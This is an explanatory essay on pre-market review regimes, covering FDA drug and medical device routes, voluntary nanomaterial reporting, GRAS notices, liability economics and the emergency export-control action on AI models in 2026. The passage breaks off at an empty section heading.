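# Pre-market review of new technologies, and the use of emergency powers when no review route fits

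## What pre-market review is and what it means for no route to fit

In pre-market review, a public authority, or a body it recognises, checks a product before anyone sells or releases it. New medicines and new aircraft designs go through this review in the United States. Advanced AI models do not have to, and in June 2026 the US government acted on two of them after release. The Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Kahn (2026) reported that the company then disabled both for everyone. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an executive order issued ten days earlier had provided only for voluntary federal oversight of such models. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks after imposing them, according to Bove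 (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The best-known reviewer is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reviewing, in its case, mostly does not mean testing. In its consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*, the FDA explains that its experts evaluate the results of laboratory, animal and human trials that the manufacturer has run, although the agency does test batches of some biological products itself. The Federal Aviation Administration works closer to the product. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that takes aviation as its pattern, the agency and the aircraft maker design the tests together and carry them out on prototypes. The reviewer can also be someone other than the authority: a mammography clinic gets its federal certificate either from the FDA or from a state that the FDA has approved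 as a certifier. (That certificate covers a facility and not a product, but the arrangement would work the same way for products.)

### Checks before sale and remedies after it

In the summer of 1937, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before 633 crates went out across the country. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison also used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover it, but *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people had died by the time they collected the remaining 234 gallons.

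That search was a recall, the withdrawal of a product already sold, and a recall can recover only what people have not yet used. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, also begins with an injury. The prospect of liability can make a company more careful beforehand, but only to the extent that the company expects a court to trace the harm to it and expects to have the money to pay. Inspection can catch problems earlier than either, because inspectors visit factories before anyone complains. The FDA inspects every infant formula plant at least once a year, but it does not approve infant formula, and registering a factory with the agency does not make the factory's products lawful to sell.

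Unlike these, pre-market review requires that the product stay off the market while someone outside the company looks at the evidence. Congress introduced this requirement for drugs in 1938, the year after the sulfanilamide deaths, with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made firms submit evidence that a new drug was safe.

### Where review regimes differ

Review is mandatory if it is illegal to sell or release the product without it, and voluntary otherwise. American food law has both kinds, sometimes for similar substances. A new food additive needs the FDA's approval, but an ingredient that scientific experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use does not. Its manufacturer may notify the FDA of that conclusion but does not have to. The manufacturer therefore decides, at least at first, whether its ingredient needs approval, so who applies an exemption is an important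 consideration when designing a review.

Some mandatory reviews require a company only to notify the regulator, while others require approval. A company with a new infant formula must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before marketing it. The agency reviews the submission and can object, but it does not approve the formula. Supplements with certain new dietary ingredients, those not marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994, need a similar notice 75 days ahead. Under an approval system, the company needs a positive decision from the regulator. US medical device law sets its requirements according to risk, with approval for the most dangerous devices and a less demanding clearance for many others.

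A drug company has the burden of proving that its product is safe and effective for the intended use. For cosmetics, the burden is on the FDA. Companies are responsible for the safety of what they sell, but the agency can act only if it has reliable information that something is wrong with a product on the market, according to its *Cosmetics Q&A*. A face cream can therefore stay on the market without any studies, while a drug cannot.

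A review route also has a default on silence, which is what happens to the product if the reviewer misses its deadline. Under the 1938 Act, a new drug went on sale if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how this default could have put thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause birth defects, on sale. The application went to Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist, because her supervisors thought it would be easy; it was the second she had ever reviewed. She refused to approve the drug because she judged the evidence inadequate, and she kept refusing despite what the FDA calls constant pressure from the company. Sixty days would not have been long enough to settle the dispute, but a request for more information reset the clock. An FDA historian interviewed for WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*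 (2024) said that this happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

The 1938 law put the burden of proof on the company but partly shifted it back to the reviewer, because a drug could be sold unless she objected in time. A reviewer with too many files had to find any objection herself, and quickly. In 1962 Congress lengthened the review period to 180 days and required companies to run clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety. Today a new drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it.

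| Product in the United States | What the maker must do before sale | If the FDA does not respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New drug, 1938 to 1962 | Apply, with evidence of safety | Sale may begin after 60 days |
| New drug today | Obtain approval for safety and effectiveness | No sale |
| New infant formula | Notify the FDA 90 days ahead | Sale may begin after 90 days |
| Supplement with certain new dietary ingredients | Notify the FDA 75 days ahead | Sale may begin after 75 days |
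| Food ingredient generally recognised as safe | Nothing; notice is voluntary | Sale is lawful anyway |
| Cosmetic, colour additives apart | Nothing | Sale is lawful anyway |

The thalidomide case also shows why a definition of pre-market review has to cover release as well as sale. Kelsey kept the drug off the American market, but *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the United States to it. Drug makers in those years routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try them on patients, a practice that a definition mentioning only sale would miss.

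### Three kinds of regulatory gap

A review route is a defined procedure with an entry test, an evidence standard, a time limit and a decision. New technologies often sit badly with such procedures. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, describe how they blur established legal categories and expose the limits of existing regulators. But people who complain that no route fits a product can mean quite different things by it, and three questions, asked in this order, separate them:

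1. Does any public authority have the legal power to check this product before sale or release?
2. If so, does the authority have a route whose entry test the product can meet and whose evidence the maker can actually supply?
3. If so, does that route have a standard that can tell an acceptable product from an unacceptable one, and enough qualified staff to apply it in time?

A "no" at any point is a regulatory gap, and each gap has its own remedy. A missing power needs legislation, while a missing route may need only a new procedure under the authority's existing powers. A lack of standards or staff calls for technical work and money. The order matters because, for example, extra staff will not help an agency that lacks the power to act.

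The FDA has no legal power to approve cosmetics such as shampoo and lipstick before sale, apart from the colour additives in them. It does have powers over cosmetics once they are on sale, so only pre-market review is missing. When one agency lacks authority, another may have it. For instance, the FDA does not regulate kidney transplants, but the Health Resources and Services Administration oversees them.

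Compounded medicines are a case where a regulator has authority over a product but no review route that fits it. A pharmacist compounds a drug by mixing or altering ingredients for a particular patient, such as one who is allergic to something in the standard product or cannot swallow the standard pill. The FDA has authority over drugs, but its approval route is designed for a manufacturer with trial results for a product that many people will take, and a preparation for one patient has no trial population. Congress therefore exempted compounders from having to prove to the FDA what drug manufacturers must prove, and the agency does not check compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. This gap is deliberate, like the one for cosmetics. The word "gap" here only describes the law, and whether anyone should fill a gap depends on how much harm the unreviewed product can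 do.

A review route can also lack a usable standard, as the example of cigarettes shows. Suppose the FDA had to judge them by its ordinary test for medical products, which is whether they are safe and effective. The agency would have a route, a form and a deadline, but it would give every applicant the same answer, because its position is that no tobacco product is safe. The review could not distinguish more harmful products from less harmful ones. Congress instead gave tobacco a different standard, under which the agency weighs risks and benefits for the whole population, including people who do not smoke. That standard still has to be enforced, and the FDA says that many tobacco products are on the market illegally.

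A review route can lack staff even when its standard is clear. When the thalidomide application arrived, Kelsey was one of a handful of medical officers reviewing drug applications under a 60-day limit. An essay from Competition Policy International argues that technology regulators depend more on finding, training and keeping people who understand what they oversee than on anything else, including technical equipment. In other cases, the standard is missing. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the US government already had a body able to test AI models before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but lacked a published standard for which findings should lead to which restrictions.

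### Emergency powers and borrowed powers

When no route fits and a decision cannot wait, governments turn to emergency powers, which are legal powers to allow, restrict or stop a product at once, without the ordinary procedure. Some allow a product to be used, such as the American emergency use authorization, which temporarily permits the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. Others halt a product that is already in use or about to be.

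The emergency power to allow a product and the power to stop one carry different risks. Wrongly allowing a product exposes people to something nobody has properly checked, while wrongly stopping one takes away something people may have come to rely on. The power to allow is also useful only where the law forbids sale without review. If a product may be released without any review, there is no prohibition to lift, and a government alarmed about it can only restrict or stop it.

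A borrowed power is one that lawmakers wrote for another purpose and that officials apply to a new product because nothing closer exists. It need not be fast. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Will Raise New Legal Questions* describes how American agencies took steps to regulate human cloning and self-driving cars without new authorisation from Congress. The emergency use authorization is fast, but it was made for its purpose. The order of June 2026 was both an emergency measure and a borrowed one. Export controls have long covered software and technical data, as Hoefer notes, but they were designed for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, and a model that anyone can query at any time does not fit that design easily.

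Borrowing is attractive because the power already exists and new legislation is slow, but courts may reject it. The legal scholars Walter Johnson and Lucille Tournas, whose argument The Regulatory Review summarises, think the major questions doctrine will hinder agencies from using existing laws on new technologies. Under this Supreme Court rule, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Johnson and Tournas think the doctrine could leave some new technologies with no regulation at all, although softer tools and some kinds of coordination between agencies would remain available. Hoefer worries instead that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and that enough of them begin to work like a rule that nobody drafted and that the affected parties never had a chance to comment on.

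Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, drew a similar distinction on the day of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that it should do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

### A few terms from AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of tasks, from drafting letters to finding flaws in software. This makes them difficult to review the way the FDA reviews drugs, because the FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and effective for its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

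A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds to an input. Developers store them in what is effectively a single computer file. As *Certified Safe* explains, anyone with a copy is in much the same position as if they had trained the model themselves, without the expense. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and such models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. This difference strongly affects what a government can do after release. A company can switch off access over the internet within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. A check before release is therefore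 close to the only check possible for an open-weight model.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm, for example by making it refuse certain requests. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as the use of prompts designed to bypass safeguards and obtain harmful content. Anthropic suspects that no developer can at present make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, a reviewer who demanded perfect resistance would have to reject every model, just as the FDA would have to reject every cigarette if it judged them by whether they are safe. A usable standard would have to specify how much resistance is enough, and against which attacks.

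## Choosing between no review, voluntary review and mandatory review

Most consumer products go on sale without any outside check, and the law relies on liability and recall for the few that do harm. Whether that is enough depends on the product and the firm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that bear on the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm it causes, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

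### When liability falls short

A firm usually knows its own product better than an official does. If it expects to pay for accidents, it will use that knowledge to choose precautions without being told, whereas a poorly informed regulator may insist on useless precautions and overlook good ones. This favours liability, but only if the firm has investigated its product's risks. The makers of liquid sulfanilamide, for instance, had not tested it for toxicity, so they had no private knowledge to act on. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims to have been hurt, while a reviewer must examine every product, including the harmless majority.

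Liability deters a firm much less when the firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets and insurance would not cover what a court ordered them to pay. A company with assets of $1 million loses $1 million whether it does $2 million of damage or $2 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to guard against the larger accident. Shavell (2005) found that such parties also take up dangerous activities too often. His model concerns individuals, though he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. A legislature can respond by requiring firms to hold enough assets or insurance to cover the harm they might cause. That may be cheaper than review, but insurers will struggle to price cover for a product with no accident history.

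Even a rich company may escape a lawsuit if the harm takes decades to appear, is spread among so many people that none of them finds it worth suing, or looks like an illness with other causes.

Regulation leaves some risk uncontrolled because regulators lack information, and liability does so because it deters too weakly. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither is necessarily better and that using them together is generally best. Introducing review is therefore not in itself a reason to abolish the right to sue.

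Recall can make up for weak liability, but only if the harm appears while there is still product left to recover.

### An invented example

In this invented example, each product of a certain kind yields a benefit of 20, all of which goes to the firm that sells it. One product in 100 is harmful and causes a loss of 5,000. A review costs 2 per product, stops 80% of the harmful ones and never rejects a harmless one.

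Without review, the average product is worth 20 − (0.01 × 5,000) = −30, so society would be better off banning the category. With review, 8 products in 1,000 fail and never go on sale, which reduces the average benefit to 19.84. Another 2 in 1,000 are harmful but pass, which reduces the average by another 10. After subtracting the review's cost of 2, the average product is worth 19.84 − 10 − 2 = 7.84, so the category is worth allowing.

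Now suppose that the authorities can spot a harmful product soon after launch and withdraw it, so that the loss is only 500.

| Loss from a harmful product | Average value without review | Average value with review | Gain from review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | −30 | 7.84 | 37.84 |
| 500, thanks to early withdrawal | 15 | 16.84 | 1.84 |

Review now adds little, and small imperfections would cancel the gain. Wrongly rejecting one harmless product in ten would alone lose 1.98. In this example, review is worthwhile only if a harmful product does more than 270 of damage after any recall. When considering a review, it is therefore often most useful to estimate how much harm would remain if officials only watched the market and reacted quickly.

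Suppose the possible loss in the example is 5,000 but the firm can pay only 500. The firm expects to pay 0.01 × 500 = 5 per product and make a profit of 15, so it launches, although society loses 30 on average. A firm that had to pay the full 5,000 would also expect to lose 30, and would either drop the product or pay for a review itself.

### How much evidence to collect before launch

Evidence about a product builds up over time, first in trials and later in ordinary use, but the example treats review as a single test. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how much evidence to collect before launch. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, nobody knows which, and everyone shares the same estimate, *q*, of the probability that it is good. Testing before launch costs money and moves *q* up or down. Use after launch also moves *q*, at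 no testing cost, but society suffers a loss for as long as a bad product stays on sale.

A planner who cared only about total welfare would use three cut-offs. She would abandon the product if *q* fell to a low value *s\**, launch it if *q* rose to a high value *S\**, and withdraw it after launch if *q* fell to *z\**, which lies between the two. A product can therefore stay on the market with evidence too weak to justify launching it. Before launch the planner can test further without exposing anyone, while after launch she can only continue or withdraw permanently.

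A firm without regulation behaves very differently. Henry and colleagues assume that customers cannot tell a good product from a bad one, so the firm earns the same from either. It launches at once and never withdraws. (If customers could tell, the fear of losing them would do some of the regulator's work.)

Liability can correct this completely if the firm collects the whole social benefit of a good product. Paying for all the harm from a bad one then gives it the planner's incentives, and the firm needs no approval. But the maker of a vaccine against a new epidemic collects only part of the benefit, because the vaccine also lets shops and schools reopen. If that firm had to pay for all the harm, it would test too little and withdraw too soon. When the benefit to others exceeds a certain size, Henry and colleagues recommend removing liability and relying on an approval authority with lenient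 standards. Below that size, they would keep the planner's cut-offs for approval and withdrawal, and use liability to stop firms from testing a product long after the evidence has become unfavorable.

They find roughly this pattern in practice. Ordinary products face little approval and a lot of liability, aircraft face lenient certification as well as liability, and drugs face demanding trials but rarely liability. American law matches the theory less closely. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval protects medical device makers from certain lawsuits, but in 2009 it refused drug makers the same protection, even though drugs are the model's leading example of a product with large benefits to others.

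The recommendation of lenience also depends on the model's assumptions that all test results are public and that liability accrues steadily while a bad product is on sale. The recommendation is less reliable for a product whose maker can hide results, or one that could cause a single loss larger than the firm is worth.

Sometimes no amount of testing before launch will reveal the harm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become visible only once they are under way and which are hard to undo. A longer review would not help much, because the missing information does not exist yet. The difficulty of reversal matters more, and a regulator may be able to reduce it, for example by allowing a small launch first.

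### The case against any prior review

The most familiar objection is delay. Henry and colleagues cite an average of twelve years from the first pre-clinical tests of a drug to FDA approval. Much of that time goes on research a careful company would do anyway, but some of it does not, and patients the drug would have helped may die in the meantime. Their families will probably never know that a treatment was awaiting approval. The victims of a harmful drug, by contrast, can be identified and can sue, so an official who approves a bad product gets into far more trouble than one who delays a good one.

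Malladi (2020) concludes in *Judged in Hindsight* that a regulator limits or delays approvals if outsiders will later evaluate her decisions knowing how things turned out, even when she is not waiting for new information. More staff would not cure this kind of delay, because it comes from how others judge her. Statistics on review times also omit products that nobody develops because the expected cost of review is too high.

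But a clear standard can also encourage some firms to enter a market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so lawsuits are unpredictable and deter useful activity as well as harmful activity. A firm may be more willing to launch if meeting a safety standard in advance reduces or removes the penalties it could face later. This benefit disappears if the firm faces the same lawsuits after review as it would have without it.

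A second objection is capture, in which the reviewer comes to serve the companies it reviews. Reviewers need specialists, and in a new field most specialists work for those companies or hope to. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go directly into the private sector. Established companies may also welcome a demanding review, since they can spread its cost over many products while a newcomer may run out of money waiting. The public then gets less competition, and not necessarily more safety. Hatheway proposes funding testers outside both industry and the intelligence agencies, but somebody would still have to choose and pay them.

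The risk of political misuse is harder to quantify. An official who can refuse permission can punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company may give in on other matters to get its product released. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks this risk is especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech. But he considers informal pressure worse than an openly mandatory review. If Congress set up the review by statute, it would at least come with published reasons, a chance to appeal and limits on what officials may do. He asks Congress for clear rules confined to significant risks. His argument is therefore strongest against official discretion, which a government can exercise with or without a formal review.

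How much delay and capture should count against review depends on the size of the possible loss. When early withdrawal limits the loss to 500, a delay that takes away a tenth of a product's earnings makes review a mistake. When the loss is 5,000, no delay would make unreviewed sale better, because never selling a product is better than selling one worth −30 on average. However, a large possible loss does not answer the objection about political misuse, because the people harmed by that misuse may have nothing to do with the product.

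### Two voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

Voluntary review seems to avoid these objections, because a company in a hurry can skip it and an official who cannot forbid a sale has less power to abuse. But companies may not take part. A firm that can pay only 500 for a loss of 5,000 has the same figures as the second row of the table, so a review is worth 1.84 to the firm and 37.84 to society. It might volunteer, but a few weeks' delay or some worry about trade secrets would be enough to deter it.

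Two governments tried voluntary reporting on engineered nanomaterials, which have structures smaller than 100 nanometres. These materials can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, and in the mid-2000s regulators knew little about their risks. US law already required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. But the law defines a chemical by its molecular identity, so very fine particles of an existing compound, such as titanium dioxide, do not count as new. The requirement therefore did not cover many of the products the EPA was worried about.

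In January 2008 the EPA asked companies to volunteer what they already knew about their nanomaterials and, separately, to join a programme of new tests. Its staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials by December 2008, and four companies had agreed to join the testing. The agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

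That estimate is rough. The EPA had no register of nanomaterials, so it compiled its total from two outside databases, which included foreign suppliers and some products outside the relevant law. When it counted chemicals instead of separate materials, it found that nearly two-thirds were missing. The content of the submissions is more informative. Companies readily described their materials and uses, but very few supplied studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, the information the EPA most needed to assess risk. The EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test voluntarily. It still called the programme a success, partly because it had learned things it would not otherwise have learned within a year.

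The British scheme drew even fewer companies. The environment department, Defra, opened it in September 2006 for two years, and a minister said it was critical that as many organisations as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). By April 2007 it had six submissions, four from industry and two from universities. Defra believed more were on the way (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later the total was nine, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The EPA's report gives a later count of eleven, nine of them from industry.

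This may be partly because Defra had not made clear what it wanted. Technology Law Source (2008) quoted a recommendation that the scheme's "objectives and data requirements" be set out more clearly. But the American scheme had a standard form and a large publicity effort, and companies still held back the most important evidence.

The EPA had stronger powers over nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals. It had received more than fifty compulsory notices for these since 2005, and it used its powers to limit uses, require protective equipment and order tests. It also used the voluntary submissions to identify several companies that had failed to file compulsory notices. This was useful for enforcement, but other companies would have learned from it that volunteering could bring new legal duties. The EPA adopted a compulsory reporting rule for nanomaterials long after the voluntary programme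 had ended.

### Why crop developers volunteered

Developers of genetically engineered crops, by contrast, have generally taken part in a voluntary scheme. For decades the FDA has invited them to consult it before they market food from a new engineered plant. The law probably explains much of their participation, because the food-additive rules also cover substances a developer introduces into a plant, unless those substances are generally recognised as safe. A developer who skipped the consultation would be risking a whole crop on its own reading of that exemption.

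The grain trade also adds pressure. Handlers mix grain from many farms, so a dispute over one variety can affect shipments from growers who never planted it, and buyers have good reason to ask about a crop's status before they accept it. These are inferences from the law and the trade, not findings about developers' motives. They suggest a difference from nanomaterials, where a company that stayed silent about an existing chemical had broken no rule and had little to fear from its customers.

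### Food ingredients and the move towards compulsory notice

The same legal exemption covers ordinary food ingredients, but the FDA now wants to end voluntary notice for them. For nearly 70 years, companies have been able to apply the exemption for themselves, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). The FDA once affirmed that ingredients qualified, but this used a great deal of its resources, according to Mondaq's *Generally Recognized As Safe* (2026). The agency proposed moving to voluntary notices in 1997 and made the change final in 2016.

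In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending the option for companies to affirm an ingredient's safety themselves, according to Mondaq. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a rule proposed on 11 August 2026, would require companies to notify the agency, with some exceptions. As of early October 2026 the rule is still a proposal, open for public comment until 9 December. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply.

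The FDA's proposed GRAS rule would not create pre-market review. According to National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, the FDA would decide within 45 days of receiving a notice whether it contains enough information to begin a review, but would not have to finish that review or approve the ingredient before it goes on sale. A company could even start selling the ingredient before sending the notice, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*. The FDA would gain a much better list of what is in the food supply and the evidence behind it, but consumers would still eat new ingredients that nobody outside the company had checked.

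Even this limited change may not survive. Arnall Golden Gregory's lawyers expect a significant legal challenge, and Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) mentions commentary that the agency lacks statutory authority to require notices. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* points out that the FDA has reversed its long-held position that mandatory notices would demand too many resources. Without more reviewers, the agency may build up a large backlog of notices. This would matter because, under the proposal, sales continue if the FDA does not respond.

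### What makes firms take part

A firm will volunteer for review if it expects to gain more than it loses in fees, delay and confidentiality. Buyers can provide that gain by refusing to deal with companies that have not been reviewed, but the reviewer has to produce something buyers can use. When a food company notifies the FDA about an ingredient, the agency may reply in a letter that it has no questions, and the company can show that letter to cautious customers. The EPA publicly listed the participants in its nanomaterials programme but gave them no verdict on safety.

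Legal risk also gives companies a reason to seek voluntary review. If the FDA finds after sale that an ingredient does not qualify for the exemption, the company faces possible seizure, penalties and a forced withdrawal. Consulting the agency first reduces that risk. Companies whose products are plainly legal to sell lack this incentive, so for a voluntary scheme to succeed, governments may first have to create a legal risk, such as by imposing a clear duty not to market unsafe products.

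Governments can also threaten to make the scheme compulsory. More than three years before the EPA's voluntary programme produced its first results, a broad group of stakeholders urged the agency to develop compulsory reporting rules alongside it and to limit its basic part to six months, according to Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. The agency did neither, and promised only, on its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* page, that an evaluation after about two years would include "consideration of use of regulatory authorities". A company could reasonably conclude from this that nothing would happen to it for years.

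A vague but frightening threat makes companies comply without knowing what would satisfy the government. Londoño makes this complaint about the voluntary federal testing of AI models, which he calls a licensing system in disguise. The government would do better to publish a draft rule that takes effect on a stated date if participation falls short of a stated level.

Such a rule needs an independent count of the products on the market, which the EPA began to assemble only after its programme was running. Without that count, nobody can tell whether 123 submitted materials are nearly all of those on the market or a tenth. A scheme is probably failing if submissions stop growing once the first publicity is over, as they nearly did in Britain. It is also failing if firms send descriptions of their products but no safety studies, or if they join the free part and avoid the part that involves testing.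 The last two signs can appear even when participation is high, because a firm can take part and still withhold its most worrying results.

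## How mandatory review works in US medical device law

When a medical device needs review in the United States, its maker cannot decline, as nanomaterial companies could. How demanding the review is depends on how risky that type of device is and whether a similar one is already lawfully on sale.

Congress created this system in 1976. The 1938 Act that followed the sulfanilamide deaths contained little about devices, and until 1976 the FDA could mostly act only against adulterated or misleadingly labelled ones. MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Policy & Legislation*, an industry guide, attributes the change to a series of device failures, above all the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that caused serious injuries and deaths among thousands of women.

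When Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, hospitals were already using bedpans, X-ray machines and pacemakers. Clinical trials of all these devices would have taken a long time, and trials of bedpans would have been pointless. Congress therefore sorted devices by risk, let existing ones stay on sale, and allowed many new ones onto the market based on a comparison with older ones.

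### Is it a device, and in which class?

A medical device is, roughly, a product that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or otherwise affect the body, and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly through chemical action. Bandages, COVID-19 tests and spinal implants all qualify.

Since the late 1980s, the FDA has applied the definition of a device to some medical software. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that this was a mistake. He quotes Vincent Brannigan, a professor who told Congress in 1986 that FDA staff saw software as "some kind of new bedpan". Brannigan accepted that software inside a device was part of the device, but thought that a program that evaluates patients without examining or treating them fell outside the definition. The FDA disagreed, so it could regulate such programs under its existing powers.

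The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sets out three classes. Class I devices carry low risk and need only general controls, such as registering the factory and following rules on manufacture, packing and storage. Most go on sale without review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements for that type of device, such as a specified test or warning label. Class III devices carry the highest risk, and their makers must normally run clinical trials.

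The FDA assigns a class to each type of device, not to each product. In the 1970s, expert panels worked through eighteen questions about a device, including whether it supported life and whether it could be dangerous when used properly. According to Kim, the manufacturer now chooses from several thousand existing categories, mainly by the device's intended use and the medical condition it is for. If the FDA does not dispute the choice, the device takes the class of its category. A company that is unsure can file a 513(g) request asking the FDA for information about how the rules apply, which costs $8,596 according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

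Sorting by category is quick, but it can put very different risks together. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software sometimes gave patients doses hundreds of times too high, and several people were injured or died in the 1980s. Kim points out that it shares a category with a clamp that holds the patient's head still during treatment. The category still has no special controls, although separate federal rules cover products that emit radiation. He says that many other class II categories, perhaps most, have none either. If so, for those devices the difference between class I and class II consists almost entirely of the review before sale. (Some AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests fit the categories especially badly.)

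### Comparison with an earlier device

The usual review for a class II device is the 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company names a predicate, meaning a device already lawfully on sale, and tries to show that its own device is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that the devices are substantially equivalent, it clears the new one.

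Clearance means that the new device compares well enough with the old one. This is evidence of safety only if somebody knows that the old one is safe, and often nobody had checked. Devices from before 1976, even high-risk types, could serve as predicates without ever having gone through review. Under the U.S. Code's *Premarket approval* section, a class III device of a type that was on the market before 28 May 1976, or a later device equivalent to one of that type, needs approval only after the FDA issues an order requiring it. Rogers (2025) notes in *Regulating the Innovators* that the FDA never issued such an order for many old types.

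Small differences can also add up. A company might clear a device made of a slightly stiffer material than its predicate, and a competitor might then use that device as the predicate for one that is stiffer still. Each comparison could be reasonable, yet the tenth device might behave quite unlike the first. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, judged the 510(k) insufficient to assure safety. Kim goes further and describes it as a route specifically designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing. That description is too strong for some files, since a company may have to run tests to show that its device performs like the predicate. But those tests support the comparison, and a company can pass without showing directly that patients benefit.

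The main argument for keeping the 510(k) is cost. Rogers cites a survey in which companies said that getting a device through the 510(k) process cost $24 million on average, compared with $75 million for full approval, and that the 510(k) process delayed their products by ten months. The survey covered 204 firms, most of them at an early stage, which reported their own total FDA-related costs, so the figures may be high. Even so, requiring full trials for every new catheter or infusion pump would make many modest improvements unprofitable. The FDA kept the route despite the Institute's criticism, and companies made 4,151 submissions through it in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

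### When no earlier device exists

Suppose a company invents a pillow that vibrates gently when a sleeper grinds their teeth, and nobody has sold anything like it. The pillow is unlikely to do anything worse than spoil a night's sleep. But the company cannot use the 510(k) because it has no predicate to name. A new device with no equivalent automatically falls into class III, so the law requires the same approval for the pillow as for a new heart valve.

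This rule is sensible because officials do not know how a new type of device fails, and starting it in the highest class keeps it off the market until someone finds out. But it classifies devices by novelty, which is a poor guide to risk. A completely new kind of pillow probably poses less risk to a patient's life than a heart valve of a familiar design.

For two decades, a company in this position could apply for full approval or ask the FDA to reclassify that type of device. Reclassification could be very slow. The FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses from class III to class II in 1994, nearly ten years after it started working on the change. Rogers attributes most of the delay to the necessary evidence being in manufacturers' confidential files.

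In 1997 Congress added the De Novo route, which lets the FDA put a new type of device straight into class I or II. According to guidance in the FDA's *(Burden Change Due to Rulemaking) De Novo Request*, Congress wanted to save the agency and companies from spending money on full approval when lighter controls would be enough. Originally, a company had to submit a 510(k), wait for the FDA to find the device not substantially equivalent, and then request classification within 30 days, as the FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* describes. The pillow company would have had to prepare a 510(k) that it knew would fail.

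Congress removed the requirement to try a 510(k) before De Novo on 9 July 2012, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*. A company can now go directly to De Novo if it determines that there is no lawful device, or predicate, to compare its own with. It can also still request De Novo after a failed 510(k), and the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) wrote both routes into regulation. The second route is available only if the FDA found no predicate, a new intended use, or technology that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A company cannot use it if its device merely performs worse than the predicate.

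### A De Novo request from start to finish

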